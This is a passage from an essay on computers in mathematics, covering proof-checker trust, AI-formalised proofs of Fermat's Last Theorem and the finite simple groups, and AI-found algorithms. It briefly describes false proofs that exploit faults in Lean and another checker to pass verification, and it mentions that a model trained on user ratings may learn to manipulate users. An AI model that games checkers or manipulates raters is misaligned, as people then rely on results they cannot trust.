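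In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner used the proof checker Coq to verify a proof of the four-colour theorem, including the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand. Readers no longer had to trust the special programs that tested the arrangements, but they still had to trust Coq's kernel, the machine running it, and the translation of the theorem into Coq's language.

According to skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, in July 2026. The proof, produced with AI assistance, exploited a fault in the kernel of Lean, the proof checker that most of the recent work uses. The developers released a fix an hour after the fault was reported to them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions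 of the kernel in several languages, and that a fault in one is unlikely to appear in another. But the release notes from Lean (2026) describe how Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both Lean's fault and a different fault in nanoda, an independent checker. Independent checks are therefore less reassuring when somebody is deliberately looking for a false proof that will pass them all.

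A checker can also give a misleading result without any fault in its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean command that extracts part of a text. At an extremely distant position, Lean's definition of the command gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that used both could establish that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything. The false proof needed an extra assumption that the compiled code was correct, and anyone who used Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen it.

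No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, so someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement. This is usually much quicker than reading the proof. Even when the statement does mean what people think, the formal proof may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found such a difference with an AI-written proof in October 2026.

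### Fermat and the enormous theorem

For years the main obstacle to using proof checkers was the work of translating proofs into a formal language. Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in, but a proof written for Lean must include them all. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that formalising a single textbook page takes several days or even weeks, provided that Lean already has all the concepts the page uses.

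Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's published proof was 129 pages long and relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the new proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote it in 11 days, an average of nearly 14 lines a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need 18 working years just to read it.

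The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them which large piece to work on next. The agents' first attempts went badly because they lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to a system that mapped which theorems depended on which others, so that each agent could see what to prove next. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that it proves the theorem as stated in Lean's main library.

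Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thought we learned nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation. This seems fair, since mathematicians had accepted the theorem for three decades and the main ideas were Wiles's. But the agents did more than copy, because they had to find the steps that human writers had left out. That takes some mathematical ability, even when a reader would call those steps obvious.

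The following month, the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups. A group describes the symmetries of something, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same. All other finite groups are built from the simple ones, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification lists 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, and proves that there are no others.

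That proof took up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), although Scientific American notes that some people put it closer to 10,000. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one gap remained until 2004, when mathematicians filled it with another 1,221 pages, according to ifeng's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that nobody had ever read the whole proof. Tymoczko's objection would therefore apply to it too, because anyone who used the classification relied partly on other mathematicians' word that their own sections were correct.

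A team led by Gonthier took six years, until 2012, to formalise the 255-page proof of a theorem by Walter Feit and John Thompson, an early part of the classification of finite simple groups. At that rate, the classification's 15,000 pages would take about 350 years, though later work could reuse some of the groundwork. In *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), a contributor to a discussion among Lean users thought it would be hopeless to ask people to formalise the whole classification, but suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. Less than two years later, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff finished it in 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines.

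The translation exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but in 34 places the agents had to depart from the proof more seriously. The worst problem was in a part called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof of that theorem was false, and that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. The error had gone unnoticed for about forty years in work that specialists regarded as finished.

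The classification itself turned out to be correct. Axiom's system and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon together repaired the argument, using a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the idea came from the people and how much from the agents. But the project set out to check an old proof and had to find a new one, which the usual exception for long calculations does not cover.

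## AI systems that find new proofs and algorithms, 2022 to 2026

The agents that repaired the classification of finite simple groups started from a published human proof, but other AI systems have produced proofs and algorithms that nobody had found before. Appel and Haken knew every instruction in the program that surprised them. Nobody wrote instructions telling these AI systems how to do mathematics, so it is harder to say what their designers put into them.

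### Weights instead of rules

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its engineers write code that takes the text so far and calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The code is fairly short, but the probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random.

Training adjusts the weights. Suppose the text is "The capital of Norway is" and the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 2 per cent. For every weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower that probability, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that raises it. It then repeats this with more text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

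This stage teaches the model to imitate what people write. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and a program checks them, for example by running the model's code or passing its proof to Lean. If five attempts in a hundred pass, training makes the choices in those five more probable. AlphaGo Zero's self-play worked similarly, with the rules of Go as the check. As Turing pointed out, rewards convey very little information, but the method works for language models because imitation has already taught them enough for some attempts to pass.

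The engineers choose the text, the problems and the checks, but they don't write rules for when to try proof by contradiction or supply anything like the list of features Samuel gave his checkers program.

The engineers who train a model are its designers in the sense used so far, because they set up the process that produces it. But the training text contains the work of millions of people, including a large part of published mathematics. If a model proves a theorem that none of its engineers could have proved, someone could still defend the claim that a program can't do more than its designer could by arguing that the ability came from those writers, who together are the real designer.

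Under that answer, the claim no longer rests on its usual reason, that the designer wrote every rule. The test is also harder, because a model has to solve a problem that none of the people who wrote the textbooks had solved. Passing a university exam isn't enough, even if the model does better on it than its engineers would.

### Fewer multiplications

Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying them was one of the first tasks where AI found better algorithms than people had. The top right entry of the product of two 2×2 matrices A and B is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries needs two multiplications, so the ordinary method takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, write out in full. Two of his products are:

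a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Added together, they give the top right entry. That saves nothing by itself, but Strassen uses each of them again in another entry.

A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For more than fifty years, nobody found a method for 4×4 matrices that needed fewer and also worked when the entries were themselves blocks.

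In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game and built a program, AlphaTensor, to play it. For 4-by-4 matrices, the board is a table of 4,096 numbers that records what the correct answer requires. Each move adds one multiplication to the method and subtracts its contribution from the table. The player loses a point for every move and wins when every number in the table is zero. A neural network proposed moves and a search tested them, much as in AlphaGo Zero. An incorrect method can't win, because the table reaches zero only if the multiplications combine to give the right answer.

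AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which computers often use. Each move in its search consisted of 48 yes-or-no choices, so there were about 281 trillion possible moves and 10<sup>679</sup> sequences of 47 moves. A person could check the winning sequence by hand in about 13 weeks of full-time work. For ordinary numbers AlphaTensor did no better than 49 multiplications, though it cut the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76. Within a week of AlphaTensor's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced one of its other methods from 96 multiplications to 95.

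Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) used language models instead of a game-playing network. A person gives it a program and a test that scores the program's results. The models generate changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version, then gives the best ones back to the models as examples. Thompson evolved his circuit in a similar way, but his changes were random, while AlphaEvolve's come from models trained on a great deal of human code.

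AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, and that program then found them. This adds another stage to what Ashby called selection amplification. The search program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It used complex numbers, but mathematicians soon found a method with 48 that didn't need them. Multiplying 1,024×1,024 matrices applies the method at five levels, so the saving reduces the total from 282 million multiplications to 255 million.

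The familiar exception for large calculations covers both systems fairly well, since people knew what a good answer would look like and the machine tried a great many candidates. It fits the general-purpose models that followed less well. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later reported that Claude had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

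### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true or false for n statements satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". There are 2ⁿ choices. Better methods avoid checking most of them, and the fastest known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). For a hundred statements, that is about 420 billion steps, compared with more than 10<sup>30</sup> choices.

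In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant ε greater than zero, no method solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>εn</sup> steps. If it is true, people might get the 1.307 down to 1.2 or 1.01, but never below some fixed number above 1. Hundreds of papers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard too.

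In October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, both companies' algorithms solve 3-SAT in this time:

2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

The O allows for a constant multiplier. As n grows, √log n eventually outgrows log log n, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, and the method beats every fixed number above 1, though very slowly. With a multiplier of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent would be three quarters of n for 2<sup>64</sup> statements and five sixteenths of n for 2<sup>1024</sup>, compared with about 0.39 times n for the old record.

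Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network in which each pair of nodes shares a line carrying a string of bits. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its lines. Exhaustive search would count the solutions by taking each possible choice of strings for the whole network, multiplying the corresponding numbers from the nodes' tables, and adding up the products. The algorithm instead rewrites this sum as several easier sums, some with minus signs, then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

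Each extra level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent by about √2. Four levels take the number of nodes from 4 to 16, 256, 65,536 and then 4.3 billion, but divide the exponent by only about 4. The exponent is inversely proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of nodes, which is why the running time contains √log n.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that the method would begin to beat older ones on general formulas at about 2<sup>2,200,000,000,000</sup> statements, which his improvements reduced to 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup>. The second number has 2.6 billion digits. OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical.

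These figures mean that no machine can run the algorithm on a formula long enough for it to help, so the models' advantage over people can't come from running it. The models found the method and proved that it works, work that defenders of the old claim usually say only the designer can do.

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day. Anthropic's paper, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives the same date for its core algorithm, which an internal version of Claude found with no human input.

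People contributed a great deal immediately afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the result well beyond 3-SAT. If a Turing machine can check a proposed answer in t steps, trying every answer may take a number of steps exponential in t. Strassle showed that a slightly faster method always exists.

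Brunner and colleagues found that much of the older work remains usable. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had made a weaker conjecture, that no method reduces the exponent from L, the length of the formula, to a smaller fixed power such as L<sup>0.99</sup>. The new algorithms don't reduce it that far, so most of the papers that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis can be based on the weaker conjecture instead, with slightly weaker conclusions.

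### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, −3, 1, 2, 10 does, since −3 + 1 + 2 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps. A related problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slightly faster methods for either problem, and many researchers assumed that nobody could reduce the exponents 2 and 3.

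Claude found an algorithm that reduces both exponents. In the versions that Alman and Vassilevska Williams published in October 2026, they are 1.9992 and 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, which the two researchers call enormous, the first exponent saves about 1 per cent of the work for a million numbers, and would halve the work only for a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers.

Both problems come down to counting overlaps. Suppose there are N employers, N applicants and a much smaller number of skills, D. For each of about N²/√D listed employer-applicant pairs, we want to know how many of the employer's required skills the applicant has. Checking these pairs one at a time takes about N²√D steps. Fast matrix multiplication takes slightly more than N² because it computes the answer for all N² pairs. The new algorithm takes about N²/D<sup>0.063</sup> steps, which is fewer than the total number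 of pairs.

The proof starts from an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones, like a branching tree. The new idea is to skip every branch that leads only to unneeded entries. The proof shows that this gives a small saving because the needed entries share enough branches. With less sharing, they could together require almost every branch.

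Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with a later set of formulas by Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, but had not succeeded. Claude's approach worked because Coppersmith's older algorithm uses a formula by Arnold Schönhage, in which each step involves few of the numbers.

An Anthropic employee exploring open problems in cryptography asked Claude, as an internal research model, to verify and improve some constructions that depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, in a single session of 16 million tokens with no human input. The algorithm undermined the assumption behind the constructions, which made it more important than the improvements the employee had requested. Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform, but the employee had not ordered Claude to find this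 algorithm.

Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two authors in September. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of Claude's steps with results that people had already proved, and worked out many of its consequences. For decades, researchers had been translating one problem into another to show that the second was at least as hard as the first. Each translation also turns a fast algorithm for the second problem into one for the first, so Claude's algorithm gave faster algorithms for dozens of problems.

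### Other results of autumn 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics in 372 groups. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the company gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and solutions took three hours of computing on average. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the local smoothing conjecture. A wave can focus very sharply for a moment, and in 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured how much smoother it must be when averaged over time. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about sets in which a needle can point in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. OpenAI published the model's proof for mathematicians to explain. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries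 in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company wants no academic credit for the models' discoveries announced that day, and that it asked groups of outside experts to make sure the researchers whose ideas the models used receive credit.

In November both companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The determinant of a 2×2 matrix is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 13×13 matrix, each is a sum of more than six billion terms. A standard shortcut gives the determinant in about 740 multiplications and divisions, or two hours by hand. No comparable shortcut was known for the permanent, and the new theorem rules one out by showing that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. This limit applies to every future designer as well as every machine. NDTV's *Claude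 Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Anthropic's version, a 70-page paper that names an internal Claude model as its author. People contributed the question and Valiant's theory.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees the same month. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. The algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links and makes no random choices. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

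Researchers had already come close to this result. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as any method based on comparing costs, apart from a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. If the new method also works by comparing costs, the 2002 algorithm has always run in linear time, and the AI's contribution was to show this.

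In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a certain function, the inputs for which it equals zero, all lie on one line, apart from a simple known set. These zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed to prove this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, in August 2026, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how it improved a bound on the proportion of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, that the zeros lie within a narrower strip around the line.

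Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof on 20 November. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he wrote that he had set the two of them on combining two very different ideas from a simpler setting, and had guided them to the right analogous situation. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote. The proof comes with 17 million lines of Lean, according to Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. When Alpöge tried to produce a version for people to read, it soon passed 250,000 pages. Reading it at five minutes a page would take about ten working years.

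### Could people have found them?

People could produce these results in principle but not in practice, as with a chess network's moves. If a model uses a hundred billion operations to produce one token, a person taking ten seconds per operation would need more than 30,000 years to produce that token by hand.

A mathematician doesn't have to reproduce the arithmetic inside the model to have the same idea. Claude produced 16 million tokens, or roughly 12 million words, on the way to the 3SUM algorithm. At a thousand words an hour, a mathematician could write that much in about six working years. The usual exception for large calculations applies to the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the text contained an idea that people had missed.

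Capacity to find is the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe what people would have found without the machines. There is a good case that people would have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis themselves. Schönhage's formula and Coppersmith's algorithm had been in print for more than forty years, and two of the leading experts had already tried something similar. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Two companies' models refuted the hypothesis at about the same time, which suggests that the result was ready for someone to find.

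People may also have failed because they weren't trying. Anyone who believes that a fast algorithm doesn't exist has little reason to spend years looking for it. Scientific American describes the Riemann hypothesis as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would consider an attempt a waste of their time. Alpöge was an exception, having planned since his student days to work on it decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. Running a model for three hours on a hopeless problem costs little, and the companies could afford thousands of failures. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no major progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success.

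This argument is reasonable for mathematicians as a whole, but it gives much less support to the claim that a program can't do more than its designer. The engineers who trained these models had not found the algorithms, and nothing suggests that most of them could have. To defend the claim, one has to count as designers everyone whose work is in the training text, as well as the mathematicians of the next century who might have found the algorithms. By that standard, the designers could have found almost anything that anyone can eventually find.

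The simpler proofs that people posted within days show that they could follow the results and improve on them. These proofs are poor evidence that they would have found the results unaided, because finding a simpler proof is much easier when you can read an existing one. The same applies to the 95-multiplication successors to AlphaTensor's algorithm.

The evidence that people can follow these results comes partly from people who worked with AI. Majdoddin wrote his paper with two Claude models, which searched for and developed the proofs while he chose the questions and directions. Brunner and colleagues came up with their main ideas in discussion, then used one of OpenAI's models to help develop and check the details. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude throughout. Impagliazzo told AFP that researchers used to do both the solving and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining.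 He now expected AI to do most of the solving and people to do the rest, but he expected this division to last only until the following year.

### Curves of high rank

The search for unusual elliptic curves has depended much more on a human idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Lines and tangents through known solutions keep producing more. The *rank* of a curve is the number of starting solutions needed to reach all the others in this way, leaving aside a finite set. For this curve it is 1.

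Finding elliptic curves of high rank is difficult, and nobody knows whether there is a limit to the rank. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, in Quanta Magazine (November 2026), describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Roughly, the technique is to start with a surface that can be cut into infinitely many elliptic curves, all of fairly high rank, and look for the few whose rank is even higher.

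Elkies's idea determined where to search, and the AI helped people search further. Three new records in four months is fast, given that the previous step, from 28 to 29, took from 2006 to 2024. But the work was divided much as it was in the four-colour proof, where people chose the strategy and the computer worked through cases. With 3SUM, the person had set a different task and Claude found the approach. Both happened in the same few months, so how much direction people still supply seems to vary by problem.

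## What people gain from machines that compute for them, 1945 to 2026

The record-breaking elliptic curves came from Noam Elkies's idea and a great deal of computer time. A mathematician who wants such a curve has little reason to care whether the machine could outdo its designer. The more important question is how much further a person can get with the machine than without it. People were making proposals about this before most scientists had used a computer.

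### What to hand over

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had coordinated about 6,000 American scientists during the Second World War, complained in *As We May Think* (1945) that research was piling up faster than anyone could use it. He pointed out that Mendel's laws of genetics were lost for a generation because his paper didn't reach the few people who could have built on it.

Bush distinguished creative thought from repetitive thought and wanted machines to do the repetitive kind, which included much more than adding figures. He argued that when people combine facts by established rules of logic, the creative part is choosing the facts and the rules, and a machine could do the rest. He thought a mathematician was mainly someone with intuitive judgement about which manipulations to use, who should be able to leave the manipulations themselves to a machine.

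Bush's best-known proposal, the memex, was a desk that would store its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm. The owner could link any two items and build trails of links. Bush imagined someone studying why the short Turkish bow seemed to outperform the English longbow in the Crusades. This person links an encyclopedia article to a history, then to tables on the elasticity of materials, and can still show the trail to a friend years later. The memex would save its owner from having to find the same items again, but the owner would still decide which ones to link.

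Bush also explained why Leibniz's early calculating machine never came into use. Building it took more labour than it would have saved, since "all it could accomplish could be duplicated by sufficient use of pencil and paper". Bush used the old claim about capacity in principle to make a point about cost. A machine that does nothing new in principle is still worth having once it costs less than employing clerks to do the same work.

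In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) called for a closer partnership between people and computers. He objected that people had to think a problem through before a computer could help, when the hard part was often working out what the problem was. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets a 20-foot sheet of numbers that took 47 seconds to calculate, but the battle is over before the results arrive.

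In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle situations too rare for anyone to have programmed for. Machines would search, calculate, plot graphs and test the hypotheses against data. He didn't expect this division to last, because he thought machines might eventually do most kinds of thinking better than people. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little thinking of military value on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

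In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, described an architect who designs a building with a computer "clerk". The architect specifies floors and walls, and the clerk draws them on the hillside. The clerk also calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road above between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

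Engelbart thought that people solve large problems by breaking them into steps small enough for a human mind, so a better tool for one small step could change everything that depends on it. He demonstrated the effect of a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, larger and less precise. He suspected that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept records differently, done fewer calculations and developed different ideas.

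At first Engelbart rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" for his project because he didn't expect to make anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it, but he thought the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods. On that view, a person can lose most of the gain without the computer. But the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero could use what they learned to solve the later puzzles without its help.

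### Licklider's 85 per cent

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He was the only subject, and he made his records less detailed after he found that keeping them was his main activity. He spent about 85 per cent of his thinking time getting into a position to think. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. After several hours of calculation to make their figures comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds.

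Suppose a project takes 100 hours and a machine does 85 hours of it instantly. The person still needs the other 15, so the project goes 100/15, or about 6.7, times as fast. If a machine takes over a fraction f of the work and needs no time for it, the limit is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about sharing a program among several processors. In practice the machine needs some time too. If it works ten times as fast as a person, it finishes its share in 8.5 hours, and the whole project goes 4.3 times as fast. If it works a thousand times as fast, the whole project still goes only 6.6 times as fast.

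The project can get past the limit only if the machine takes over some of the judgement. If it also does 10 of the remaining 15 hours, the project goes 20 times as fast, and if it does 14 of them, 100 times as fast. Somebody who cares only about speed therefore gains the most by handing over the last few hours of judgement, which Licklider wanted to keep for people.

Checking the machine's work also takes time. Let c be the time a person needs to check a piece of work, as a fraction of the time they would have needed to do it. Then, if the machine itself is instant:

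speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + cf)

| Share of the work the machine does | No checking | Checking takes a tenth as long as doing | Checking takes half as long as doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6.7 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 2 |

If a machine does all of a person's work, but checking the result takes half as long as doing the work by hand, the machine can only double the person's speed. If checking and correcting take longer than doing the work by hand, the machine slows the person down.

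These formulas compare the same project with and without the machine, which probably understates the gain. Licklider's 6.7-fold speedup applies only to the work he was already doing, and he admitted that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on how much clerical work it involved. Suppose another project needs the same 15 hours of judgement but 10,000 hours of calculation. It would take one person about five working years, so hardly anyone would start it alone. With a machine that calculates instantly and whose results need no checking, it takes 15 hours, which is nearly 670 times as fast.

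### When checking is quicker

Cole spent three years of Sundays finding the factors of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, but anyone can check them in less than an hour, which is less than a thousandth of the time he took.

As numbers get longer, the work of finding their prime factors grows much faster than the work of checking them. Multiplying two ten-digit primes takes 100 single-digit multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about half an hour at ten seconds a step. Finding the primes from their product by trial division could mean trying most of the 455 million primes with up to ten digits. With 20-digit primes, the multiplication takes about four times as long, but there are about five billion times as many primes to try. Much better methods of factoring exist, but multiplication is still far easier.

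Anyone can check a number's factors by multiplying them, without trusting whoever found them or understanding the method. People can therefore safely accept factors from a machine that is much better than they are at finding them. Proof checkers extend this kind of checking to mathematics in general.

Many useful answers are harder to check. A delivery driver can quickly add up the length of a route through fifty towns, but confirming that no shorter route exists may take as much work as finding the shortest one. A programmer reviewing someone else's code may need nearly as long to understand it as to write it, and can still miss a fault.

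Learning from a plan's results is hardest when they take years to appear. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of designing a public transport system, where evidence about long-term success arrives only after ten years. A planner who waited for each result before trying the next design would see four results in a forty-year career. People can train a machine on something quicker to measure, such as users' satisfaction, but the machine may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

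### Training a stronger assistant

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks that are too hard for a person to do or to judge. It uses one person and many copies of an AI assistant, which begins by answering at random:

1. The person takes a question, splits it into smaller ones, gets answers to those from copies of the assistant, and combines them.
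2. A second model learns to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves the person from doing it every time.
3. This model works with copies of the assistant to answer many more questions.
4. The assistant learns to give those answers directly, and the process continues with a better assistant.

The assistant starts out random and useless, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the assistant learns to answer those. With its help, the person can then answer slightly harder ones.

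One of the test tasks can be pictured as 64 numbered chairs, with a rule that determines which chair each sitter moves to whenever a bell rings. To find out where the sitter in chair 5 will be after 40 rings, a person asks one copy of the assistant where that sitter will be after 20 rings, then asks another copy where someone in that new chair will be after 20 more. An assistant that can handle 20 rings therefore helps to train one that can handle 40. Starting from a single ring, six doublings reach 64.

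If every question splits into five and the process runs for ten levels, the final assistant imitates a team that has answered 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, small questions. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search in a similar way, but Go has rules that determine who won. In iterated amplification, the only standard is how the person splits up questions and combines the answers. Having no outside standard would let people use the method for transport planning, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the method is working.

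The assistant learned all five test tasks, nearly as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of answers. But a program written for each task was used in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments didn't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

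The method works only if a person with several copies of the assistant does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues thought this likely, because organisations often outperform individuals and even a small improvement in each round would be useful. The main objection is that some problems may not divide into parts that can be solved separately. A mathematician may need to hold a whole problem in mind to notice what connects its parts, and Ashby's lock that gives no sign of progress until every dial is right can't be divided at all. Errors can also accumulate over many small answers, as they do in a long calculation by hand.

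The trained assistant also may not reach its answers the way the person would. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person also inspects the assistant from time to time during training, with the assistant's help.

Later tests gave mixed results. Around 2019 the research group Ought had programmers work on puzzles in relays, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. Turing's clerk could continue from a note because the rules fixed every step, but these programmers had to spend part of their ten minutes working out what the others had been thinking. The relays solved some puzzles, so splitting a problem this finely is at least possible.

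In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. People could judge each stage without reading the book. Readers who knew the books gave about 5 per cent of the model's summaries a score of six out of seven, similar to the average score for summaries written by people. But many of the model's summaries were more like lists of events than coherent accounts. This fits the objection, because a connection between two distant chapters can disappear when a model summarises each passage separately.

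The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem successfully divided up an enormous job, but Wiles had already supplied the main ideas and Lean could check every piece. A transport planner isn't given the main ideas and has no equivalent way to check each part of a plan.

### Chess with a computer's help

In 1998, Kasparov and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each using a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

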